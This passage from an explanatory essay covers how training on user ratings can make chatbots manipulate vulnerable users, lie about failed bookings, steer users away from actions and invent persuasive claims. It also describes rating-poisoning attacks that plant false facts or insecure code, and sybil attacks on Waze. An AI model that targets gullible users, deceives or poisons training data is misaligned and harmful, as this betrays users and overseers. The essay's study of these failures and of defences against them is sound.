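Targeting raises the average by only 0.12 points, but a model can still learn it because this kind of training uses the conversations with the most extreme ratings. Suppose one round has 160 conversations, three of them with gameable users. If those three users give encouragement a 9 and nobody else gives more than an 8, all three conversations are among the ten that count as thumbs-up. Roughly 2 percent of the users then supply 30 percent of the positive examples.

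A developer who looked only at averages would see a slightly more popular chatbot that gave good advice 98 percent of the time. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two harmful ones on average, and about one sample in eight would include none. A reviewer who found two would take them for occasional slips unless they noticed that both involved the same kind of person.

### How the chatbot recognises them

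Because a note calling someone gullible is an obvious clue, Williams and colleagues also tried a meaningless one. In this version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first.

They also removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell the groups apart only by how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. Deleting a chatbot's memory of its users would therefore not reliably prevent it from targeting the gameable ones.

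Half of the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, however, which makes weak clues much more useful. With the ratings in the table, encouragement earns a higher rating on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any clue that is more common among them than among other users is enough, but if only 2 percent are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common. The notes in the main experiment probably met that standard easily, because Claude had instructions to write the trait into them. Real users give less clear clues, although a year of chats may contain many of them.

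### Why users are easier to target than paid raters

When a chatbot answers a user who may rate the reply, it has information about that user from the message and perhaps from earlier conversations. A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's message, so the chatbot has no information about the rater. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, such as the convincing arguments that misled the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues.

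If the 1,000 people in the table were anonymous raters, the chatbot could not identify the 20 gameable ones. Across all 1,000, sound advice would average 7.90 and encouragement 2.14, so training would favour sound advice. This protection is weaker when raters write their own messages, because what they write reveals something about them.

Williams and colleagues compare targeting to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An attacker usually plants the trigger, but here the users' own ratings created it, and the trigger was a type of person. The same mechanism produces personalisation that users want, such as short answers for those who prefer them, but it also means a chatbot can learn which users like to hear that they should keep gambling.

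### Changing users instead of serving them

The idea that a system might gain by influencing its users predates chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considered a news recommender that can predict clicks more accurately either by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Inflammatory stories, for example, might drive away moderate readers and leave a more predictable audience.

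A learner doesn't necessarily exploit such an opportunity. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program predicts two random numbers at every step, and the most accurate prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes less variable and easier to predict at the next step. With ordinary training, the program didn't learn to exploit this, because each prediction was corrected without regard to later ones. The researchers then trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this selection added, the program could learn to predict the second number less accurately to make the first easier to predict later.

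A company selects in a similar way if it keeps whichever version of its chatbot has the happiest users after a month. Even if each round of training is based only on single replies, the company may choose a version whose users are happiest because it changed them.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

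The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained mostly exploited weaknesses their users already had. The risky-advice setting comes closest to changing the user, because the chatbot persuaded users to do something and their enjoyment of it then raised the chatbot's later ratings. However, these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase much further. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a chatbot would gradually make somebody more dependent on it.

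### Remedies that produced subtler steering

One obvious remedy is to continue safety training alongside the training on user feedback. Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round, but even when these made up 75 percent of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. This is probably because general safety examples rarely cover the exact situation in which a gullible user rewards bad advice, so the model can learn from both the examples and the feedback without much conflict.

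The researchers also had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried guiding it with a simple instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In one version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples in training. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Suppose a lie earns a rating of 9, a discouraging remark a 6 and an honest report of the error a 3. If the filter removes all the lies, discouraging remarks earn the highest rating left. GPT-4o-mini often failed to label this steering as harmful, even though its input included the errors and its instructions described hiding them as deceptive. A stronger judge might well catch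 more of it.

A stronger judge might help less in therapy talk and politics, where the filter already removed most of the harmful conversations and left mostly borderline cases. The chatbot still learned to give harmful replies, apparently because repeated training on borderline replies pushed it toward more extreme ones.

### Tests that barely moved

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity would not have alerted a developer to the manipulation. In the sycophancy tests, the model either answers a quiz question after the user says what they think the answer is, or comments on a poem the user says they like. In the toxicity test, it completes unfinished sentences. Training on gameable users often left these scores unchanged, including when only 2 percent of the therapy users were gameable.

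Safety data improved the models' results on these tests but did not fix their behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer relying on the tests could easily have concluded that the remedy had worked. A more informative test would be to take real messages, change only what the chatbot knows about the user, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues did this with pairs of nearly identical users and saw the advice change. But testers have to guess which details to vary, and few would think to vary the user's favourite colour.

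The chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write down its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it also wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs about methamphetamine to keep him coming back to therapy. A model's written reasons may not be what caused its answer, so this apparent strategy may not have been deliberate.

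### Repeating the experiment with other models

The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the experiment assumed the users' weaknesses. Some details were also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently failed and risky acts that consistently turned out well. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users with such weaknesses would be enough. Later experiments had mixed results on whether other models would target that minority.

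Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In risky advice and politics, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

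To find out why, they changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in therapy talk only once the notes described users as vulnerable and the two groups no longer wrote in different styles. Larger models seem to treat an explicit sign of vulnerability as a reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing an approval-seeking tone and exploiting it. This fits the earlier finding that the chatbot learned to target users by favourite colour faster than by gullibility.

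The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to each message and learn from the differences in their ratings. This method can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model sometimes writes one for that message, which safety training makes less likely. The original method picked the highest- and lowest-rated replies from a large pool, so one unusual reply could have a large effect. In therapy conversations, two models without safety training became about as exploitative as the much smaller chatbots at the bottom of the size range, so the protection came from safety training rather than size.

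A developer could not have predicted the outcome from the models' first replies. Three of the Qwen models treated both groups alike at the start and then developed very differently from one another. Most existing safety tests did not predict the outcome either, though a sycophancy test did for risky advice. Half the users in this study were gameable, so it did not test whether models trained with its gentler method would also learn to identify gameable users if they were only 2 percent of all users.

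*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B became substantially less honest once nearly 40 percent of its users gave biased feedback. That threshold is much higher than 2 percent, but it is based on an overall honesty score. The two results are compatible because a model that lies to only a few users can keep a good overall score.

The problem also arises when the reward is a change in someone's beliefs rather than a rating. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. A simulated juror reported how likely it was to convict, and the prosecutor's reward was the increase in that figure. With jurors who were hard to persuade, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Some of these claims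 may have been honest mistakes, because the trained models had become worse at recognising when what they had invented was false.

### What real users reward

Meta has trained a much larger model on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and rewarded it for replies likely to receive a heart emoji, and separately for helpfulness and safety. They then compared versions of the model on live users, with at least a million messages for each version.

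The version with the strongest heart reward received 28 percent more hearts, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. It also learned to try to end chats, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations it said goodbye repeatedly.

Repeated goodbyes are much less harmful than encouraging an addiction, but they show that a large model with real users can learn to win approval without being more useful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's emotional state is especially important. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated vulnerable people differently. When they gave hearts less weight in the reward, the model received 9.7 percent more hearts, its helpfulness score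 fell by only 4 percent, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

Anthropic's data offer some support for the assumption that people reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. That is a sixth of the 2 percent in the experiment, and not all of these people would reward harmful advice, but a popular chatbot would still talk with a great many of them.

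In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or make personal decisions for them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Ratings were well below average when users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, which suggests that people often rate a harmful reply poorly only after they notice the harm.

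These ratings can't show what the same users would have thought of a better reply, and a risky conversation may not have harmed anyone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. That makes it a less dangerous training signal than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but on 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, selecting the answers it scored highest didn't make those replies much more or less common.

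### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

If people punish harm once they notice it, a developer could ask them to rate advice after they have seen its results. For most advice, that would take too long. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed simulating the results instead. In its shopping example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot knows whether each model has it. Under ordinary training, the chatbot earns a good rating by falsely saying that a model has 8K. Under the RLHS method, a simulated customer buys the television, learns that it lacks 8K, and only then rates the advice. The chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer, because the simulated outcome does not depend on what it said.

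Liang and colleagues used both methods to train chatbots with simulated customers, then tested the chatbots on 200 real people, who shopped for products to meet assigned requirements.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

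Participants rated the chatbots almost identically right after the chat, so a company that compared only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. Of the remedies tested so far, this one has the best evidence from real people, though the participants were not spending their own money and the chatbot's claims were easy to check.

Hindsight would be harder to apply to therapy talk, because a simulator has to guess what a gambler will do next month, whereas it can look up the resolution of a television. Hindsight also fails when the user never discovers the harm, as with the Claude users who went on believing something false.

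Wei and colleagues had some success with a remedy that doesn't depend on the user noticing anything. They told their simulated prosecutors which methods of persuasion were acceptable, trained them on a few honest examples and penalised them for dishonest methods. The combination balanced persuasion and honesty better than any of its parts alone. Teaching the models to detect invented claims did not reliably make them more honest. The penalties still depend on a judge recognising dishonest methods, and in the booking experiment the judge often failed to notice when a chatbot was subtly talking its user out of a trip.

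## False inputs from users: fake traffic jams and fake ratings

Users can also give a system *false inputs*, which are reports, signals or ratings meant to deceive it, often to change what it does for other people. Navigation apps have dealt with false inputs for more than a decade, mostly by relying on other drivers to correct them. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings can't rely on other users in the same way.

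### A resident against Waze

While Leonia used the law to keep drivers off its streets, Timothy Connor of Takoma Park, Maryland, tried submitting false reports to Waze. Roadworks had closed a nearby route for months, and the marked detour was several blocks away, but Waze and other apps sent drivers on a shortcut past his house. Traffic on the street rose by several hundred cars an hour, according to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*.

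Connor complained to the police and the public works department. He and his neighbours put up "No Through Traffic" signs, and he set out two plastic figures to warn drivers about children. A car hit one figure and somebody stole the other. A city councilman asked Google to take note of the official detour, but the traffic continued.

Connor then began sending Waze false reports. He told a reporter that they "didn't do much", and within two weeks they had stopped appearing on the map. The NZ Herald, which carried the story in 2016, also described campaigns in which several neighbours reported the same blockage to make it more credible. Reason's *The War on Waze* mentions fake accidents and speed traps in Tel Aviv.

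Julie Mossler, Waze's head of communications, replied that other drivers would soon expose an invented accident, because "the next 10 people" to pass would report that the road was clear. The company also said it could tell when a phone wasn't moving and that it suspended users it suspected of tampering with the map.

Mossler's argument depends on how many users drive past. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, found that a report lasted about 30 minutes unless two "not there" answers in a row deleted it. If one passing user in 20 answers, two answers would take about four minutes to arrive on a road with ten users a minute. On a lane with two users an hour, they would take about 20 hours, so the false report would stay up until it expired.

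One afternoon Connor counted a vehicle every two seconds on his street, so the traffic he was trying to stop included many people who could contradict him.

A false road closure is harder to correct because it sends away the drivers who could contradict it, as a reader commented under Schneier's *Waze Data Poisoning* (2016).

### Drivers who exist only in software

*Exploiting Social Navigation*, by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues at the Technion, a university in Haifa, showed that an attacker can fake a traffic jam without help from neighbours. The researchers ran copies of the Waze app on a computer and gave them invented positions. Fifteen simulated drivers were enough to put a traffic jam on the map of the campus. Waze then replaced a three-minute route with a four-minute one. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the simulated drivers had stopped.

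Ben Sinai and colleagues also found that hazard reports did not change Waze's routes, although a driver who saw several hazards reported on a road might choose a different road. If Connor reported only hazards, this may be another reason his reports had so little effect.

Wang and colleagues simulated drivers on a much larger scale. They ran 1,000 fake vehicles on a single server and sent them slowly along an empty highway in rural Texas. A jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the hour-long test. To avoid misleading real drivers, the researchers ran the tests in the middle of the night and ended a test if a Waze user came near, which happened twice.

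On a road without other Waze users, one slow fake vehicle was enough to make Waze show a jam, which lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past. When honest drivers brought the measured speed back to normal, the jam disappeared within two to five minutes.

Honest drivers' ability to counter fake speed reports on Waze depended on their numbers. Wang and colleagues worked out that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group of cars instead of simply averaging their speeds. This brought the estimate closer to the true speed when most cars were honest, but moved it further away when most were fake. If three honest cars travel at 60 miles an hour and one fake car reports 10, the plain average is 47.5, while their formula for Waze's estimate gives about 57. If three fake cars report 10 and one honest car travels at 60, the average is 22.5 and the formula gives about 13. In one test, three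 fake vehicles kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, although two others, standing in for honest drivers, kept passing at high speed.

### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulls a handcart with 99 real phones through Berlin and the streets turn red on Google Maps. The Next Web reported that he had done it the previous summer and released the video for the app's 15th birthday. According to Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*, he got the idea at a May Day demonstration, when the app showed the crowd as a traffic jam.

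The phones could all report their true positions and speeds and still create a fake traffic jam, because the app wrongly assumed that slow phones on a road were in slow cars. A check for invented positions would have found nothing wrong.

But according to Android Authority, Weckert said the map showed normal traffic again when a vehicle drove past at normal speed. One vehicle could hardly have outweighed 99 phones under the rule that Wang and colleagues inferred for Waze, so Google Maps probably combined its data differently. Wang and colleagues had also found that the fake jams they created on Waze did not appear on Google Maps, although fake accidents and roadworks did.

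### Trusting devices that have met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that checks whether phones are physically near each other, since software can fake a reported position but not physical presence. The app would occasionally ask two phones that appeared to be close together to confirm it over WiFi, which has a short range. In highway tests, the phones succeeded 98 percent of the time when they were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10 percent of the time beyond 140 metres. Each success would create a link between the two devices.

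Over months, these links form a network. A few places, such as hotels and cafés whose WiFi networks have known addresses, serve as trusted starting points. The software calculates how likely a short random walk along the links from a trusted point is to end at each device. It divides the result by the device's number of links to get a score, so that a device doesn't score highly merely by having many links. An attacker's fake devices can all link to one another, but they connect to everyone else only through the real phones that the attacker carries. Few random walks cross those connections, so the fake devices get low scores.

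The researchers tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 fake devices. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen fake device would score lower than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the attacker had one real phone, this chance stayed above 0.983 even after 50,000 links to honest users. Lowering it to 0.5 took at least 500 real phones, and someone would have to drive all of them around.

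Smaller groups were harder to detect. The result was 0.99 for 100 fake devices, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. This matters because 15 simulated drivers were enough to fake a jam on the Technion campus, and one was enough on an empty road. The defence would mainly stop attackers trying to control traffic across a whole city. It would not reliably stop someone like Weckert either, because his phones could meet other phones in the street.

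Some honest users would lose influence too. If Waze distrusted the lowest-scoring tenth of those 11,000 devices, it would distrust 1,100, at least 100 of them honest even with a perfect ranking. New users and people in the countryside would be particularly at risk, because their phones have been near few others. A driver on a country lane may also be the only person who can report a fallen tree there.

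### What Waze changed, and what is known now

Wang and colleagues' slides, *Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, give a timeline of Waze's response. The researchers told Waze and Google about the problem in November 2014. By October 2015, Waze had stopped uploading positions while the app was in the background and had begun hiding where trips started and ended. After press coverage in April 2016, it disabled social features in older versions and disguised the messages between the app and its servers, but the researchers decoded the messages within a day. In May it removed usernames and required new users to verify a phone number.

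Most of these changes dealt with a different danger the researchers had found, in which fake devices could secretly follow real drivers on the map. Only the phone check also made it much harder to send false reports in bulk, and Wang and colleagues warned that attackers could get around such checks. The timeline does not show Waze adopting the network of meetings.

Recent false road closures on Google Maps look more like faults than attacks, but the causes are not always public. After the app showed false motorway closures in Germany in May 2025, Engadget reported that it was unclear whether it had malfunctioned or somebody had interfered. Google said that its sources included user input. For more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed, and drivers who left it clogged the city at rush hour. The City of Wiesbaden's *False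 Report Circulated for Hours* gives no cause but quotes the head of the transport department demanding corrections "within minutes, not hours".

The case counts against Mossler's argument even if there was no attack that day. Even on the A3, one of Germany's most important motorways, honest drivers can correct a false closure only if the app lets their data overrule it.

### Ratings that plant a false claim

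A chatbot's users can get it to produce a false statement and then give that statement a thumbs-up, even though they can't write its training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on such ratings would make the chatbot repeat the falsehood to other people. The attacker in the experiments could send messages and rate the replies, like any other user, but had no access to the company's systems.

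They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers. They simulated an attacker's ratings for 10 percent of the answers and took the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The training mainly used KTO, which learns from single ratings.

One attack tried to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. When choosing between a true and a false statement about invented things like this, the original model chose the false one 5 percent of the time. Training raised that rate to 51 percent with one version of the attack and 65 percent with another. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the weaker version left the model with almost no preference between true and false statements. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

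Another attack used false financial news. The original model already picked the false headline 34 percent of the time, and 200 hostile ratings in a training set of 2,000 raised this to about 81 percent. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile ratings with 10,000 honest ones, the figure was still 73 percent. Reducing the hostile share from 10 percent to 1 percent left more than four fifths of the increase in place.

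*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from earlier research on web text, that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

The attack on ratings was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When it was trained on 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, 10 to 40 percent of them hostile, the model answered from what it had learned before and did not repeat the false facts. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16 percent of its answers contained the false claim. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice results overstate the danger of planted facts.

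Insecure code was an exception. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile, the model left out a standard security check in 60 percent of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a new fact. Many programmers skip that check, so the model's training data probably included plenty of code without it.

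The effect was far smaller with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, than with KTO. The researchers report an effect of 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open ones, although they call this comparable to the KTO result. Finding an effect with both methods still suggests that the weakness isn't limited to one of them.

The experiments also don't show that the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to produce a false statement on request in 43 percent of attempts, but they could not train it on their ratings. Companies may filter ratings, and OpenAI combines them with other reward signals, which should weaken an attack that relies on ratings alone.

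### Why honest ratings don't correct false ones

Hillel and colleagues think the attack still works when hostile ratings are mixed with honest ones because the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings are about other subjects and don't counteract them. For example, a thumbs-up for a good pasta recipe gives the model no evidence about the stock market.

Suppose an attacker sends 100 false inputs to a system that also receives 10,000 honest ones.

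| Target of the attack | Honest inputs about the target | False share of all inputs | False share of inputs about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy motorway | 900 | 1% | 10% |
| Lane with no other users | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| Question that many people ask | 900 | 1% | 10% |
| Invented animal | 0 | 1% | 100% |

The lane is as vulnerable to false reports as the invented animal is to false ratings, so drivers have no advantage in principle. In practice, someone who fakes a jam usually wants to divert traffic, and the drivers in that traffic can correct the report. But a false claim about a small company can be useful to an attacker even if no other user has rated an answer about it.

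Drivers who reach the spot can also see that there is no accident, whereas a user who reads a false profit figure may rate the answer highly because it is clear and confident. That honest rating then strengthens the false claim. Users can give a thumbs-down to errors they recognise, so false claims about famous events should be harder to sustain, but few users would notice a missing security check in a program that runs.

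A fake traffic jam disappears within half an hour unless somebody keeps it going, but a false claim that a chatbot has learned can last until the company retrains the chatbot, and longer if the new data don't contradict it.

### What defences cost honest users

Ben Sinai and colleagues thought the most secure way to check drivers was through mobile phone networks. Waze could verify each user's phone number and compare the phone's reported position with the antenna it is using. But Waze would probably have to pay the network operators, and some honest drivers would refuse to have their movements tied to a phone number. At the time of the Technion study, Waze asked people to prove they were human when they deleted an account, but not when they opened one. The researchers took this as a sign that Waze didn't want to put off new users.

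Identity checks alone do little to protect ratings, because one verified customer could submit all 100 hostile ratings. If the system also counted at most five ratings per user on the same subject, the attacker would need 20 verified accounts. Without identity checks, the attacker could get around this limit by opening more accounts. Even with identity checks, the limit would also restrict honest experts. An accountant who asks about tax all day would soon reach it, although their ratings of tax answers are probably better than most people's. The Ukrainian who sent 347 reports about enemy troops would also have reached any ordinary limit.

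A system can also check inputs against other evidence, but ignoring every input that conflicts is risky. Wang and colleagues warn that if Waze ignored all inconsistent reports, attackers could disable the service by sending contradictory data. The first honest report of a fallen tree would also contradict the app's existing data. It is safer to respond to a conflict by looking for more evidence, for example by asking the next few drivers.

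For chatbots, the equivalent is to check whether an answer is true before training on its rating. OpenAI already does something similar when it uses users' complaints about factual errors to choose test questions for a separate grading model. Such checks are expensive, and they can penalise a user for knowledge the grader lacks. Cheaper filters may check only a text's form. Zhang and colleagues examined code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty material to the programs that collect training data. Two thirds of the samples had defects, yet 93.6 percent of the samples passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95 percent of real code.

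Waiting to use people's input does much less harm for a chatbot than for a map. If Waze held back each hazard until a second driver reported it, and a reporting driver came along every ten minutes, a ladder in the road would stay off the map for about ten minutes after the first report. A chatbot company can hold ratings for weeks and look for a sudden burst of praise for one unusual claim. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) similarly recommends comparing copies of web pages made at different times and treating newly added comments as riskier. It also suggests giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, though this would also reduce the influence of honest anonymous writers. Cursor has a new model every five hours, so it would have to slow down to wait like this.

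### Protest and sabotage

Weckert wanted people to notice his false traffic jam. He published his method under his own name and told Android Authority that "small, simple hacks can break down" complex systems. Google responded with a joke about users travelling by "car or cart or camel". The hack was a protest, or at least art with a message. The false jam vanished when a car drove past, and it probably did almost no harm to other drivers.

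Connor's case is harder to judge. He had tried the police, the city and the company first, and his complaint about safety was reasonable. But he acted in secret, and if his reports had worked, many of the cars would have gone past somebody else's house because, as Mossler said, "the traffic has to go somewhere". That makes his reports closer to self-help than to protest, although the harm he risked was small. A false closure of a main road would be much worse. The mistaken closure of the A9 in Scotland trapped villagers at home and, as deCourville notes, brought speeding drivers onto a narrow road.

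Someone who plants false financial news through ratings has no such excuse. The news harms users who trust it, and the attacker may profit by trading against them. Insecure code planted the same way can expose the customers of a company that has never heard of the attacker. Both are sabotage, even if the attacker sincerely objects to how AI companies get their data.

Zhang and colleagues studied people who do object, in Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. Only 4.6 percent of the anti-AI actions they found involved data poisoning. "Image cloaking", which alters pictures to make them harder for a model to learn from, was far more common. People who posted about anti-AI actions were less likely than others in the same community to post abuse, which suggests that many of them see what they do as legitimate resistance. An artist who cloaks their own drawings mainly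 affects companies that train on them, but faulty code from Poison Fountain is unsafe to run whatever the motive behind it, and it could end up in the work of programmers who have taken nothing from anyone.

A city can reduce traffic on a street by changing the street itself, without giving navigation apps false data. When drivers avoiding roadworks in Portland, Oregon, crowded onto a road the city had redesigned for cyclists, officials placed barrels on it to keep through traffic out. The publisher of a local cycling site said that the apps reacted "pretty quickly". The barrels may also have sent some cars down other streets, but the officials had to answer for that decision to the people who lived there.

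## Whose wishes the system should follow

The officials who put barrels on a Portland street had to choose between drivers who wanted a way round the roadworks and cyclists who wanted a quiet road. Developers of apps and chatbots face similar choices, but a simple argument suggests that they can leave the choosing to their users:

1. A system should do what its users want.
2. Users' behaviour and ratings show what they want.
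3. So a system that learns from users' behaviour and ratings does what it should.

Both premises of the argument have problems. The argument is still attractive, because the obvious alternative is for a company to decide what is good for millions of strangers.

A system also affects people who don't use it. The apps that sent drivers through Leonia did what the drivers wanted, but residents could not get out of their driveways. Users' interests also conflict with one another, as the dispute over consent to Google's rerouting experiment shows. One could amend the premise to say that a system should do what its users want unless this harms other people too much. But users' ratings can't show when that happens, because many of the people harmed never rate anything.

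What people choose is a poor guide to what they want when the system has limited their options. A driver who takes one of three suggested routes shows only that it looked better than the other two. If the app never suggests the river road, its records will make that road look unpopular.

The same rating can mean several things. Suppose three people give a thumbs-up to an answer that recommends a small company's accounting software. One likes the short format and wants more answers like it. Another has used the software for a year and is confirming the facts. The third works for the company. Training on pooled ratings treats all three clicks alike, but a developer ought to give shorter answers to the person who wants them, check the customer's report and throw out the employee's rating.

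A rating also covers only a short time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, although people use them for much longer. They warn that models may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection. A reply that comforts someone on one bad evening may do harm if they hear it every evening for a year.

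### Three roles of one person

The same person can give an AI system instructions, supply it with evidence and belong to the public it affects. Much of the confusion about whose wishes to follow comes from treating users as if they had only one of these roles.

Suppose a nurse lives on a side street near a busy highway and drives to a hospital across town. She tells her navigation app to find the fastest route, and her phone supplies evidence about traffic. When there is a jam, the fastest route takes her past other people's houses, and the same rule sends other drivers past hers. She wants the app to choose the fastest route when she is driving, but she would vote against that rule when she is at home. If she reports an imaginary crash outside her door, as Timothy Connor may have done in Takoma Park, she is using her position as a source of evidence to get what she wants as a resident.

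A chatbot user can be in a similar position. A man who plans to leave his job and sell candles tells the chatbot to be encouraging, an instruction that concerns only his own conversation. He gives the answer a thumbs-up before he knows whether the business will work, so the rating reflects only how the answer made him feel. If the company trains on that rating, the chatbot may become more encouraging to everyone, including his sister, who is about to ask whether to lend him her savings. He might well want it to be frank with her, even though he asked it to encourage him.

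When people give instructions, the system should give those instructions a lot of weight in their own affairs and much less in other people's. When people provide evidence, the system should weigh it by its reliability, regardless of the result they want. As members of the public, people should count equally, whether or not they use the system. Pooled ratings follow none of these principles. Someone who rates 200 answers has 200 times the influence of someone who rates one, and someone who never uses the system has none.

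### Wishes that the system can change

The simple argument also assumes that users' wishes stay the same whatever the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its model includes a person's "cognitive state", θ, the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person judges things. An action a can change both the outside world, from s to s′, and the person's cognitive state. The person scores a step as R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can have different scores under different cognitive states.

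A developer who wants the highest total over H steps therefore has to choose whose scores to add up. Three of the possibilities are:

- the person before the system's influence, θ₀, who scores every step
- the person during each step, θₜ, who scores only that step
- the person afterwards, θ_H, who scores every step in retrospect.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how these can conflict. A man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. He writes only if his AI assistant encourages him.

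Suppose that in each of three months the assistant can either encourage Derek to write poetry or leave him alone. When it encourages him, he spends the month writing and hates it. When it leaves him alone, he doesn't write, and the longing returns. He gives a month of poetry 10 points when he longs to write and −10 when he is writing. He gives an ordinary month 0 in either case.

| What the assistant does | Score from Derek before | Score from Derek during each month | Score from Derek afterwards |
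|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourages him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him for two months, then stops | 20 | −20 | 20 |
| Encourages him for all three months | 30 | −30 | −30 |

If the assistant follows Derek's earlier wishes, it should encourage him throughout, although he will be miserable. If it follows his wishes during each month, it should leave him alone, although he will never do what he most wants to do. If it follows his wishes afterwards, it should encourage him for two months and then stop, so that the longing returns in time for him to look back with approval. This last plan is the most troubling, because the assistant gets a good verdict by choosing which version of Derek will judge it. The original version of the example leads to the same three policies.

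Carroll and colleagues say that existing training methods come close to some of these standards. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time relies on what users want at each step. RLHF resembles the retrospective standard because raters judge finished answers. A model can gain by influencing their judgment. Waiting to collect ratings until people have seen the outcome, as in the television experiment, would help less if the chatbot could also change what they cared about.

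Planning further ahead can give a system a stronger incentive to influence people. Suppose Bob gives 10 points to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and then gives 100 points to a day with them. If each day is scored by the wishes Bob holds that day, showing him conspiracy theories for two days scores −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone scores 20. Over three days, showing them scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system does best by converting him.

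Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but it would not prevent all harmful influence. Clickbait gets the most clicks today and erodes trust later, so a system that ignores the future has no incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to reduce clickbait.

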